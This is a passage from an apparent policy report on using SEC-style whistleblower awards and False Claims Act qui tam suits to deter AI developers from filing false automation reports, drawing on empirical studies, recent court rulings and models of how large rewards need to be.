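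Some evidence suggests that enforcement cases go better when an employee has come forward. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared SEC and Justice Department cases about false financial statements with and without a whistleblower. They identified whistleblowers partly from 934 allegations of financial misconduct in retaliation complaints that employees filed with a federal workplace agency between 2002 and 2010. In cases with a whistleblower, companies and employees faced higher penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

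These differences may not be due to the whistleblowers. A large fraud probably troubles more employees than a small one and also leads to a larger fine, so larger fines would accompany tips even if the tips made no difference. The study also covers only cases that regulators pursued, so it can't show how often they ignored a good tip, as the SEC did when Harry Markopolos warned it about Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme five times over nine years. All the complaints came before the SEC's award programme opened, so the results concern employees who reported without the prospect of an SEC award.

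### Do awards make companies more honest?

A programme can catch more fraud without deterring companies from committing it. Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count undetected frauds, and because the SEC's programme applied to almost every listed US company at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used differences in state law to test the federal programme's effect. Before 2011, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that could reward someone for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Managers of those companies already had a reason to fear paid informants, so the new federal programme should have affected those companies less. Berger and Lee compared them with companies that faced this threat for the first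 time, using data on more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. To estimate hidden fraud, they used the F-score, which predicts how likely a company is to have misstated its accounts from data such as its performance and how it raises money.

The estimated likelihood of fraud fell by 12 to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Berger and Lee multiply the midpoint, 17%, by another team's estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are engaged in fraud, which implies that the programme stops about 1.9% of all large listed companies from committing fraud.

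The causal claim depends on managers having taken the state laws seriously. Berger and Lee describe accounting fraud that hurts a pension fund as potentially covered by those laws, but managers may never have considered this. If so, the laws were not deterring the comparison companies before 2011, and some other difference between the groups produced the result. Companies that attract state pension funds may well be larger or more stable, and the comparison begins in the financial crisis, which hit companies very differently. The F-score could also fall because managers learned to hide fraud better. Lee's estimate of the state laws' effect changed from a 7% reduction in Lee's 2017 dissertation to an 11.5% reduction in the work with Berger. The main estimate may be too low, however, because the comparison companies also came under the federal programme in 2011, and any effect it had on them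 reduces the measured difference.

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar conclusion using a different method, which they describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). They looked at accruals, the amounts a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. A statistical model predicts normal accruals from cash flow, revenue and equipment, and a large gap between predicted and reported accruals suggests aggressive accounting. In a large sample of listed US companies from 2006 to 2014, these gaps were about 11% smaller after the programme began. A separate measure of the probability of fraud also fell.

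An 11% drop over those years could have many causes, including the recovery from the financial crisis and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, so Wiedman and Zhu ran three further tests. Health-care companies, which already faced whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act, showed no significant decline. US companies improved more than Canadian ones. Among 224 companies with ratings of their internal reporting systems, those with poor systems improved most. The last result is the most convincing, because a general recovery would not obviously help companies with poor reporting systems most, though badly run companies may also have had the most room to improve. The other two results are weaker, because health care went through major legal changes of its own in 2010 and Canada had a milder financial crisis.

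Companies had lobbied against the programme, arguing that employees would bypass internal hotlines and go straight to the SEC. But Wiedman and Zhu found that companies disclosed fewer weaknesses in their compliance and internal reporting systems after it began. This could mean that the systems improved, or only that companies admitted to fewer problems.

The two studies together make it fairly likely that awards deter some false reporting, and a reasonable guess is that they reduce it by between a tenth and a fifth. That would be a modest effect for AI. If six of the forty automation reports each year were false, a 17% reduction would leave about five. The effect could be larger for automation reports because little else would expose a lie, whereas auditors, analysts and shareholders' lawyers could already expose one at a listed company. It could be smaller because developers may gain more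 from lying and have fewer employees who know the truth.

### Who sorts the tips, and who gets the money

Platt's main criticism is that private lawyers, rather than SEC staff, decide which tips get attention. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022), he summarises records, obtained under freedom-of-information law, of every successful whistleblower at the SEC and CFTC up to 2020. People with lawyers won twice as many awards as people without. They received five times as much money in total from the SEC and 28 times as much from the CFTC. One law firm's clients received two-thirds of everything the CFTC paid out. About a quarter of the SEC's money went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC.

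Lawyers usually charge 30 to 40% of an award plus costs, so an insider who wins $4 million may keep less than $2.8 million. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries took as much as $300 million up to 2020, or nearly a third of the total, though he later put their share at up to a quarter. He argues that the SEC could have used that money to roughly quadruple the staff who sort tips. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers' Role in Whistleblower Programs* reports that his proposals include capping fees and setting ethics rules for contact between whistleblower lawyers and SEC officials.

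Whistleblower advocates dispute the suggestion of favouritism. *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program* (Schweller and Schepis, 2022) uses the same SEC records and counts 64 law firms with successful clients, of which 12 (19%) had employed former SEC lawyers. It also counts 54 people who won awards without a lawyer. The outlet that published it campaigns for whistleblowers, and a whistleblower lawyer represented the outlet in obtaining the records, but the numbers weaken Platt's case. If the 12 firms' clients received about a quarter of the money, their share was only slightly larger than the 19% of firms that represented them.

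Platt's comparison of people with and without lawyers has a similar problem. Lawyers who work for a share of the award choose the cases they expect to win, so their clients would do better even if the lawyers added nothing. The SEC doesn't publish how many tips come from people with lawyers, a figure that would settle part of the question.

His criticism of the programme's secrecy is stronger. The SEC's 2022 report left out the share of tips that started investigations, the share of awards that went to insiders and the number of lawyers in its whistleblower office. Defenders reply, in Whistleblower Network News' *Lawyers React to Bloomberg Law Hit Piece on Dodd-Frank Act*, that anonymity is one of the law's most important features. That justifies hiding names and perhaps companies, but it's hard to see how a percentage covering dozens of awards could identify anyone. The share of insiders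 matters because outsiders can win awards too. In 2022 the SEC awarded $14 million to Carson Block, an activist short seller, who bets that a company's shares will fall and then publicises its faults. An AI scheme that paid mostly for outside analysis would do little to expose a false figure that only insiders can check.

### What would carry over to automation reports

An AI regulator could copy most of the SEC's procedure. Insiders can rely on a guaranteed minimum percentage, a fund keeps awards out of the annual budget, and lawyers can pass on a tip without revealing who sent it. The $1 million sanction threshold would have to change, because a single false statement under California's SB 53 cannot bring a sanction above it.

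The studies of the SEC's programme are a poor guide to whether awards could replace audits, because listed companies had to be audited both before and after it began. Berger and Lee found no effect on audit fees, so awards do not appear to have made those audits cheaper either. Audited accounts also help informants. An accountant who reports inflated revenue can point to invoices and bank records that an outside firm has examined, and anyone can calculate an F-score from a company's published accounts. For automation reports, the law would first have to require such records, as the sample duty is meant to do. Economists also could not repeat these studies on AI developers, because ten companies are far too few to detect a 17% change in the likelihood of lying.

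Securities fraud also has victims whose losses can be calculated, which supports large sanctions. Of the $1.095 billion the SEC obtained in fiscal 2026, $752 million was disgorgement (the return of illegal profits) and interest on it, and only $343 million was penalties. An understated automation figure may cause no loss that anyone can calculate. The developer gains a delay in regulation or a lead over a competitor, and a court would struggle to value either in dollars. Without disgorgement, nearly all the money for awards would have to come from a penalty that the law sets in advance.

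The SEC also had decades of experience when its programme opened, yet it took about four years to pay its first 22 people. Even in fiscal 2026, a weak year, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions. A regulator supervising ten developers might go years without a case. Its staff would get little practice, and the first employee to report a false automation figure would risk their career with no past awards to judge the agency by.

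## What False Claims Act suits by insiders show

If the SEC ignores a tip, the informant cannot take the case any further. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the Union Army, lets insiders sue the company themselves in the government's name. Private parties have filed more than 18,000 of these "qui tam" suits since Congress strengthened the Act in 1986, so there is much more evidence on them than on any other way of paying informants.

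### From sealed complaint to payment

Suppose a hospital clerk knows that her employer bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people, for treatment it never gave. She has to hire a lawyer, because courts don't let whistleblowers bring these suits without one. The U.S. Code requires her to file her complaint with a federal court and give the government a copy, along with substantially all her evidence. The court keeps the complaint under seal for at least 60 days so that the Justice Department can investigate before the hospital learns of the suit. The department can ask for more time and usually does. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reports that most suits stay sealed for about two years.

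The department then decides whether to join the suit, which it does in about a quarter of cases. If it joins, it runs the case and the clerk receives 15 to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25 to 30%. A hospital that loses can owe three times what it overcharged, plus a penalty for each false claim and the clerk's legal costs.

Even then, the government keeps much of the control. According to a Department of Justice primer (2011), it can dismiss or settle the suit over the relator's objection, as long as the court gives her a hearing, and she needs the government's consent to settle or drop the case herself. Other rules discourage opportunists. A relator who merely repeats allegations from the news usually has no case, one convicted of taking part in the fraud gets nothing, and one who sues frivolously may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

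Only the first person to file can sue over a given set of facts. In the running example, ten employees know that the developer's true figure is 40% rather than 15%. Under a qui tam law, each would risk losing the award by waiting, and none would know whether a colleague had already filed, because the first complaint is secret. This could make a tip more likely, but it could also push people to sue on thin evidence. A relator's name also usually becomes public when the court unseals the complaint, whereas an SEC informant can stay anonymous to the public.

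### How much the right to sue alone has been worth

The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* separate the suits that the government joined from those that relators pursued alone.

| | Fiscal year 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Recoveries where the government joined | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Recoveries where it declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
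| Recoveries in cases without a relator | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Awards to relators | $330 million | $10.0 billion |

The 1,297 suits broke the record of 980 from the year before. The government declines to join about three-quarters of qui tam suits, but relators who continued alone have brought in only 13% of the money from qui tam suits since 1986. This may be because the government picks the strongest cases or because its lawyers and investigators strengthen the cases they join, but the statistics can't separate these two explanations.

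In 2025 the share from declined suits jumped to 43%, but the government may never collect much of that money. Relators in those suits would be due at least $570 million on $2.29 billion, but they received $44 million because the department pays awards only on what it has collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes a $1.6 billion verdict, under appeal, against Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen.

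For AI, the right to sue alone would therefore help mainly when the regulator is too timid, too busy or too close to the industry to act on a good tip. It probably wouldn't uncover many more false reports than a regulator doing its job would.

### Do suits reduce false claims?

Medicare has a problem much like an AI regulator's. It pays hospitals and doctors according to what they report about their own work, and it has few other records to check those reports against. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) used Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016 to estimate how much some of the largest successful suits changed what providers billed. The study groups dozens of suits against hundreds of defendants into four cases, which Leder-Luis's conference poster of the same title lists as outlier payments (extra money for unusually expensive hospital stays), Botox, kyphoplasty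 (a spinal procedure) and unnecessary hospital admissions.

Spending on a suspect treatment might have fallen without any suit. For each case, Leder-Luis built a comparison from similar types of care that the suit did not affect, weighting them so that their combined spending followed the same path as spending on the suspect treatment before the suit. If spending on another type of care had risen similarly in a different year, Leder-Luis shifted that data in time to line up the two rises. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the treatment and its comparison after the suit, minus any extra spending on substitute treatments.

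Over the first five years, these gaps totaled $18.9 billion, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements. The whole qui tam system cost federal agencies less than $108.5 million in 2018. But these suits were among the biggest successes, so the return on an ordinary suit is probably much lower. Some of the spending that stopped may have been for proper care that doctors became afraid to bill for, although Leder-Luis found no sign of harm to patients in the kyphoplasty case.

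The estimates cover all providers that might have billed in the suspect way, not just the defendants. For AI, this suggests that one successful suit over, for example, bundling tasks to lower the reported share could deter the other nine developers. The regulator would probably still need to audit. The Government Accountability Office estimated that $48 billion, or 8%, of payments in Medicare's traditional programme were improper in 2017, three decades after Congress strengthened the Act. That figure includes payments with missing paperwork as well as fraud.

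Insiders don't expose most corporate fraud either. Dey and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%. These frauds all predate the SEC's award programme, so employees might expose a larger share now, but that share would have to be several times larger before auditors became unnecessary.

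### Does more money bring better cases?

Critics of rewards expect them to attract weak cases and to draw employees away from internal complaints. Dey and colleagues tested the first claim on 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012, using a list that the law professor David Engstrom had obtained from the Justice Department. They tested the second on the 1,335 suits that employees had filed and for which court documents were available. Three appeals courts had made suits more lucrative in their regions. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit stopped the government from blocking settlements in suits it had not joined. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let damages exceed the amount in the original complaint, and a 2007 case in the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages. The study compared courts in these regions with courts elsewhere, before and after each decision.

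Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating each one. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Employees who sued were no less likely to have complained inside the company first. Dey and colleagues conclude that the extra money did not mainly attract meritless suits.

The evidence that money brings more suits is stronger than the evidence about their quality. As the study acknowledges, the Ninth Circuit's decision gave the department a new reason to join suits, which was to stop relators and companies from making deals at the government's expense. Companies facing larger damages also have more reason to settle, whatever the merits. The data leave out roughly 2,500 suits from those years because they were still sealed. A 6.9% rise in a system that already paid well also can't show how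 many AI employees would come forward if the law went from paying nothing to paying millions.

### What happens to the people who sue

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 whistleblowers who had brought cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. All received money, with a median of $3 million after legal fees and taxes, but their cases took nearly five years on average. Some secretly recorded colleagues for investigators. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies they sued, 18 said the company had pressured them, at least eight described devastating financial losses, and only two still worked in the industry. The prevailing view was that the money had not been worth the personal toll.

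None of the 26 said that the money had motivated them, and only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. Many of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work. People who have collected millions have a reason to play down the money's influence, so their answers are weak evidence. Even if the answers are true, the reward may still have been essential, because lawyers who work for a share of it would otherwise have had little reason to take the cases.

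Dey and colleagues studied a broader group, including relators who lost, and found milder effects. Relators' incomes were up to 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar colleagues at the same firm. But the study estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so it may miss the losses of people who lost a job but stayed in the same house for years. The expected award was about $140,000 (an 18.5% chance of a settlement, times an average settlement of $3.8 million, times a 20% share). That average is also misleading, because more than four in five relators could expect nothing.

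An expected $140,000 would give an AI researcher with $2 million in equity at risk little reason to report. The people with the best evidence may also be the least likely to sue. Rank-and-file employees filed about 59% of the employee suits, middle managers 27% and senior managers 4%. At an AI developer, the managers who run the ratings might come forward, but the executives who ordered the change probably wouldn't.

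The delay is another problem for AI. A developer would file twenty quarterly reports in five years, and the models described in the first would be long obsolete by the time a court ruled that report false. A regulator could use the relator's evidence to audit the next report, but only without revealing the sealed suit.

### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam suits also carry a legal risk that agency awards avoid. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several other companies, alleging that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to increase Medicare payments. The government declined to join. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case and became the first federal judge to hold the Act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* summarises her reasoning.

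1. The Constitution requires the president, the head of a department or a court to appoint every officer of the United States.
2. A person is an officer if they exercise significant federal authority and hold a continuing position established by law.
3. A relator exercises significant authority by enforcing federal law on the government's behalf.
4. A relator holds a continuing position, because the Act sets out a relator's powers, duties and pay.
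5. Nobody appointed Zafirov, so she could not bring the suit.

Much of the argument on appeal concerned a relator's authority. According to Mondaq's *FCA At A Crossroads*, the government's lawyers argued that a relator can do nothing on her own except file a sealed complaint, and cannot command government resources. They added that such suits were routine in the early republic. The defendants replied that relators start cases in the government's name, pursue them as they like and win judgments that bind the government, all without meaningful supervision.

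The Eleventh Circuit reversed Mizelle's decision on 1 September 2026 without settling that dispute. It held that relators are not officers, whatever their authority, because they do not hold a continuing position. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected the appointments argument, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

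The Eleventh Circuit sent the defendants' two other arguments back to the lower court. These rest on the parts of the Constitution that give the president executive power and make the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants argue that a private person who sues in the government's name takes over part of that job without being under the president's control. According to an older Congressional Research Service report, courts have generally rejected the faithful-execution argument because the government keeps enough control over the suits. The Supreme Court may still take up the question. Justice Clarence Thomas raised it in a 2023 dissent, and Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Landmark Constitutional Challenge* reports that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett also want the Court to consider it in a suitable case. Other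 challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits in September 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

The provisions therefore remain in force. The safest design for an AI statute would require the regulator's consent before a relator could continue a suit alone. But a regulator that wanted to ignore a tip could then also stop the suit, which would leave the relator with little more than an SEC informant has.

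### When a false automation report could be a false claim

Suppose the Defense Department pays a developer $200 million a year for access to its models, and the contract makes accurate automation reports a condition of payment. If the developer knowingly reports 15% automation when the true figure is 40%, and then sends an invoice, a relator could argue that the invoice is a false claim. In a case described in Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *MORSECORP, Inc*, a defence contractor agreed to pay $4.6 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with required cybersecurity controls. This is a fairly close precedent because it also concerned how a company ran its internal systems. A relator's share of $4.6 million would be between $690,000 and $1.38 million.

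The size of the government's loss would be hard to settle. The developer would say that the department lost nothing because it got the models it paid for. The department could say that it would never have paid a developer that lied about its research, so it lost the full $200 million, which the Act would triple to $600 million.

The same false figure would usually fall outside the Act if the developer published it voluntarily, sent it to California under SB 53, or filed it with a federal regulator that pays the developer nothing. A federal contract would change this only if the figure mattered to the government's decision to pay. A duty that existed only in contracts would also not cover developers that don't sell to the government.

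The Act also covers people who knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government, such as importers who evade customs duties, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. This provision could reach more developers if Congress charged them a fee that rose with their reported share of automation. A developer that understated the share would then underpay the fee, and a relator could sue over the difference.

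Such a fee would deter lying badly, because it would give developers another reason to lie. Let *D* be the fee that a false report avoids and *G* the developer's other gain from the report. Triple damages make the sanction 3*D*, so lying does not pay when

*p* × 3*D* > *G* + *D*.

To deter underreporting, the chance of detection, *p*, has to be above one-third, however large the fee. With a quarterly fee of $4 million per percentage point, the developer in the running example would avoid $100 million in fees by reporting 15% instead of 40%. If its other gain is also $100 million, *p* must exceed two-thirds, compared with one-quarter under the flat $400 million sanction. An honest developer at 40% would pay $160 million every quarter.

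### A penalty in place of the government's loss

A new statute would therefore do better to set its own penalty than to rely on tripling a loss. The Act's additional penalties for each false claim are far too small to copy. Kesselheim and colleagues put them at $5,500 to $11,000 in 2010. These penalties can add up for a hospital that files thousands of claims, but a developer that filed four false reports a year would have owed at most $44,000 for them.

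The penalty could instead grow with the size of the lie, as damages do. For example, the law could exempt the first five percentage points of error and charge $20 million for each additional point. A developer that reported 15% when the true share was 40% would owe $400 million. The court could calculate the gap from the records that the sample duty requires, without deciding how much the developer gained from the lie or anyone else lost.

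The penalty also has to be large enough to make a suit worthwhile. In a simplified version of the model in Leder-Luis, a relator and their lawyer sue only if

*π* × *s* × *R* > *C*,

where *π* is the chance of winning, *s* their share, *R* the amount recovered and *C* the cost of the case. With a 20% chance of winning and a 25% share, a $400 million penalty makes the case worth $20 million to them. SB 53's maximum of $1 million makes it worth $50,000, which wouldn't pay for years of litigation. The model also leaves out the later false reports that a suit prevents, because relators earn nothing for those. Relators may therefore bring too few suits even when penalties are high.

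A developer would probably object that the government has lost no money for a relator to recover. Courts let relators sue over harm they did not suffer because relators "stand in the shoes of the United States", as the Congressional Research Service puts it. The best reply is that breaking a federal reporting law injures the government even when it loses no money. The U.S. Code gives some support for basing a scheme on penalties, since the government can already pursue a false claim through an administrative penalty, and the relator keeps the same rights when it does.

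The record of declined suits suggests making the award programme the main route and private suits the backup. An insider would first send the regulator a tip and could sue only if the regulator had not acted after, say, a year. If the regulator acted on good tips, there would be few private suits, and developers would rarely have to defend their research records in court. Congress should put the right to sue in a separate provision, so that the award programme would survive if the Supreme Court struck down that right.

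## Setting the size of the reward

An award programme or a right to sue will produce few tips if insiders expect that using it will leave them worse off. A rough calculation shows how large the reward must be and how far present penalties fall short of funding it.

### The insider's calculation

Suppose one of the ten employees in the running example cares only about money. She faces the same kind of choice as a relator deciding whether to sue, except that *C* is now her personal cost, which she bears whether or not the tip leads anywhere. If *q* is the chance that a true tip ends in a sanction that the government actually collects, and *r* is her share of the sanction *S*, she reports when

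*q* × *r* × *S* ≥ *C*.

This *q* is narrower than *p*, the developer's overall chance of being caught, which also depends on audits and on whether anyone sends a tip.

Suppose reporting would cost an employee $2 million, about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI, and her report has a 30% chance of success and would earn her 30% of the sanction. Each dollar of the sanction is then worth nine cents to her on average, so the sanction has to reach about $22 million before she gains by reporting. With a 10% share, it has to reach about $67 million.

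| Sanction | Expected award at a 30% share | Expected award at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (the cap in California's SB 53) | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| $22 million | $2 million | $0.7 million |
| $67 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| $300 million (3% of a $10 billion turnover) | $27 million | $9 million |
| $400 million (the running example) | $36 million | $12 million |

The right-hand column is the safer guide. The SEC sets the percentage only after the case ends, so a cautious insider would count on the minimum.

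A $300 million fine is more than enough to persuade her to report, but it would not deter this developer if the regulator relied on tips alone. Even if somebody always reported, the developer would expect to pay 30% of $300 million, or $90 million, which is less than the $100 million it would gain by lying.

Real insiders need more than these break-even figures. If a lawyer takes 35% of the award and the insider receives the money after five years, discounted at 10% a year, the required sanction rises from $22 million to $55 million. Most people would also turn down a gamble that only breaks even. Suppose an insider has $4 million in total, would certainly lose half of it by reporting, and values each doubling of her wealth equally. If she has a 30% chance of receiving an award, it must multiply her remaining $2 million by about ten. That requires an award of about $18 million, compared with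 $6.7 million under the simple break-even condition, and a sanction of about $60 million if she receives 30% of it.

Doubling *q* halves the sanction she needs, so a higher *q* helps as much as a higher fine. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) model an employee who decides whether to accuse a firm and a court that sometimes rules wrongly. In their model, nobody reports if the award is below a certain minimum, because employers can retaliate in ways that no court will see, such as withholding a promotion. Greater accuracy in court is the only change that always helps, because it makes true tips more attractive and false ones less so. The model's courts are right more than half the time, so an award equal to the penalty for a false tip plus twice the harm from retaliation is enough. At a 30% chance of success, the award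 has to be more than three times the harm, even with no penalty for false tips.

### What AI staff stand to lose

Nobody seems to have measured the personal cost of reporting for AI staff, so any estimate is partly guesswork. For example, an engineer who earns $500,000 a year could lose $2 million by reporting: $500,000 from a year out of work, $600,000 from earning $150,000 a year less for the next four years outside the leading developers, and $900,000 in forfeited unvested stock.

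Senior researchers can lose far more. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If the reward were 30% of the sanction, someone with that much at stake would need a sanction of $1.1 billion. In practice, a scheme would have to rely on tips from less senior employees or people who have already left.

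Equity adds a cost that arises only if the tip succeeds. Suppose the engineer also owns $20 million of shares that she can't yet sell, and exposing the lie would cut their value by 20%. The award must then cover $2 million / 0.3 plus another $4 million, or $10.7 million in all, which requires a sanction of about $36 million. The fine alone would rarely cut the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars by 20%, but the true figure might trigger the rules that the developer lied to avoid, and those rules could cut it that much. If the company were listed on a stock market, staff could sell before they report, though selling because of what they know could be insider trading. Some contracts may also let the employer take equity back, which would raise the cost further.

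The job market is also small. If the nine other developers in the example avoid hiring her, she has to leave the field. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit and expect anyone who reports to face serious social consequences. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati suggests that young staff at a start-up may need larger rewards than older workers about to retire from a car manufacturer, because the young have more of their careers to lose. AI developers look much more like the start-up, so their staff may need the larger rewards.

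A flat percentage ignores these differences. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) compares rewards based on the employer's gain from the offence with rewards based on the worker's productivity, and finds the productivity-based rewards better once effects on hiring are counted. A regulator can't observe productivity but can see pay, so it could guarantee a minimum award of a set number of years' salary. With a 30% chance of success, the engineer would need about thirteen years' salary to cover a $2 million loss. A minimum that large only makes sense where the fine is much larger.

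### Why the best reward can go up and then drop to zero

The insider's condition gives the smallest award that gets one person to report. A government, however, wants to stop the developer from lying without paying for invented accusations. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) works out the best reward for that aim. In its model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee then decides whether to report. Reporting harms the employee personally, and a false report has some chance of succeeding.

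A small example, simpler than Givati's own model, shows the main effects. One employee knows whether the developer lied. Her personal cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to *K*. A true tip succeeds with probability *q* and a false one with probability *e*. If the award is *A*, she sends a true tip when her cost is below *q* × *A*, and she would invent a false one when it is below *e* × *A*. Lying must raise the developer's expected sanction by at least its gain *G*, which requires

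*A* ≥ (*K* × *G*) / (*S* × (*q*² − *e*²)).

If *K* is $4 million, *q* is 30%, *e* is 10%, and the gain and sanction are the usual $100 million and $400 million, the award has to be $12.5 million. Changing the inputs gives Givati's results.

- If the possible personal cost doubles, so does the award, to $25 million.
- If the sanction rises to $500 million, the award can fall to $10 million. What matters is the gain relative to the sanction, so a minor violation with a small fine may call for a larger award than a serious one.
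- If false tips never succeeded, $11.1 million would do. When they sometimes succeed, a larger award restores the advantage that honesty loses, because the extra money brings in more true tips than false ones.

The last effect stops at $13.3 million, where everyone who could send a true tip already does and more money brings in only false ones. If false tips succeeded more than about 12% of the time, no award would deter this developer, and the government would do best to offer nothing. Givati finds a similar reversal for the harm suffered by people who report. The best reward rises with that harm up to a point, after which society does better to tolerate the violation than the harm. That argument seems weak for automation reports, since hiding a dangerous level of automation could do far more damage than one lost career.

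False tips are the greater danger because the usual percentages produce very large awards when fines are large. A 10% award on a $400 million fine is $40 million. If 10% of false tips succeeded, every employee in the example would gain by inventing a violation. Lying would then cost the developer only $80 million more than honesty, which is less than it would gain from the lie. If only 1% of false tips succeeded, the same award would easily deter the developer from lying. The SEC's percentages are therefore safe for large AI fines only if the regulator rarely believes a false tip.

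Givati also compares rewards with investigators, which bears on whether tips could replace audits. A reward only transfers money, whereas an investigation uses up an investigator's working time. In his model, rewards are better when the risk of a successful false report is small enough. But the model assumes that an employee knows about the violation, and an AI developer can try to ensure that few employees do. A regulator also needs its own investigators to check what the employee reports.

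### Keeping the award below the sanction

Beri and Baker say the award must be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise the developer and the insider could agree to break the law, pay the sanction, claim the award and share the difference.

Suppose a state that caps penalties at $1 million uses tax revenue to pay the engineer the $6.7 million she needs. A developer could file a false report, have a friendly employee expose it, and split a $5.7 million profit with the employee. Barring people who took part in the violation from receiving awards would prevent some of these deals, but only if the regulator could prove that the employee and the developer had worked together. A workable award has to be between *C* / *q*, which is $6.7 million here, and the sanction *S*, so no award can work under a $1 million cap, even with outside funding.

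If the award is smaller than the sanction, the developer can outbid it. In an extension of their model, Buccirossi and colleagues let the firm offer the employee a private benefit in return for silence. They find that if such a deal costs nothing to arrange, the award might have to exceed the fine to prevent it. In the running example, a tip costs the developer an average of $120 million (30% of $400 million). An insider who expects a $36 million award and a $2 million personal cost would stay silent for a little over $34 million. The developer could offer that as a retention grant or a promotion, without mentioning the report.

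The best protection against a developer buying off insiders is the number of people who know about the lie. Ten insiders would want about $340 million between them to stay silent, far more than a tip would cost the developer. Three would want $102 million, slightly more than the lie is worth, but two would want only $68 million, which would make lying profitable again. With a 10% award share, each insider would settle for about $10 million, and a developer could buy off nine people for less than its gain. This favours a share near 30% over one near 10%, provided that the regulator can keep false tips from succeeding.

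Beri and Baker would set rewards for AI staff above the SEC's range unless the fines are large enough to provide the extra incentive. They would consider paying less to people such as auditors, who already have reasons to look for violations, and lower rewards could also suit the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed. They also warn that companies might use a very generous programme as an argument against audits. If a legislature accepted that argument, it would lose its check on cases in which everyone who knows about a violation has been bought off or has too much to lose by reporting it.

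### Who reports when there is no money in it

So far we have assumed that the insider cares only about money, but most people who report also care about other things. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, and the other from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they filled in up to 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, and compared several accounts before deciding what had motivated the whistleblower.

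| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | at least 87% |
| Financial motives of any kind | 27% |
| A grudge | at least 33% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the tip | 40–83% |

The low end of each range counts the unclear cases as "no", and the high end counts them as "yes". The financial figure includes people who hoped for a reward from their own organisation. Only 17% had a financial motive from outside it, which is where an award would come from. But money was rarely on offer, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. With so few cases, chance alone makes the 27% consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

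The sample also consists of people who succeeded and became well known, so it leaves out people whose tips went nowhere or who decided to keep quiet. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who stayed silent had faced, but that information was too thin to publish. The focus on well-known cases probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story.

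Morality also stood out in a much larger survey that avoids the bias towards fame. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes how James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz analysed answers from more than 42,000 US government employees. Moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work did.

Neither source can show how many more people would report if they were paid. Both describe people who come forward when there is usually no award, and who therefore need one least. The scheme has to persuade colleagues who knew the same facts but stayed silent to protect their careers. The frequent doubt that anyone would act on a report is more useful for designing the scheme, because it corresponds to a low *q*, which a regulator could raise by winning cases and publicising them.

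### Could payment weaken the moral motive?

Let *M* be the amount that doing the right thing is worth to an insider. She reports when

*q* × *r* × *S* + *M* ≥ *C*.

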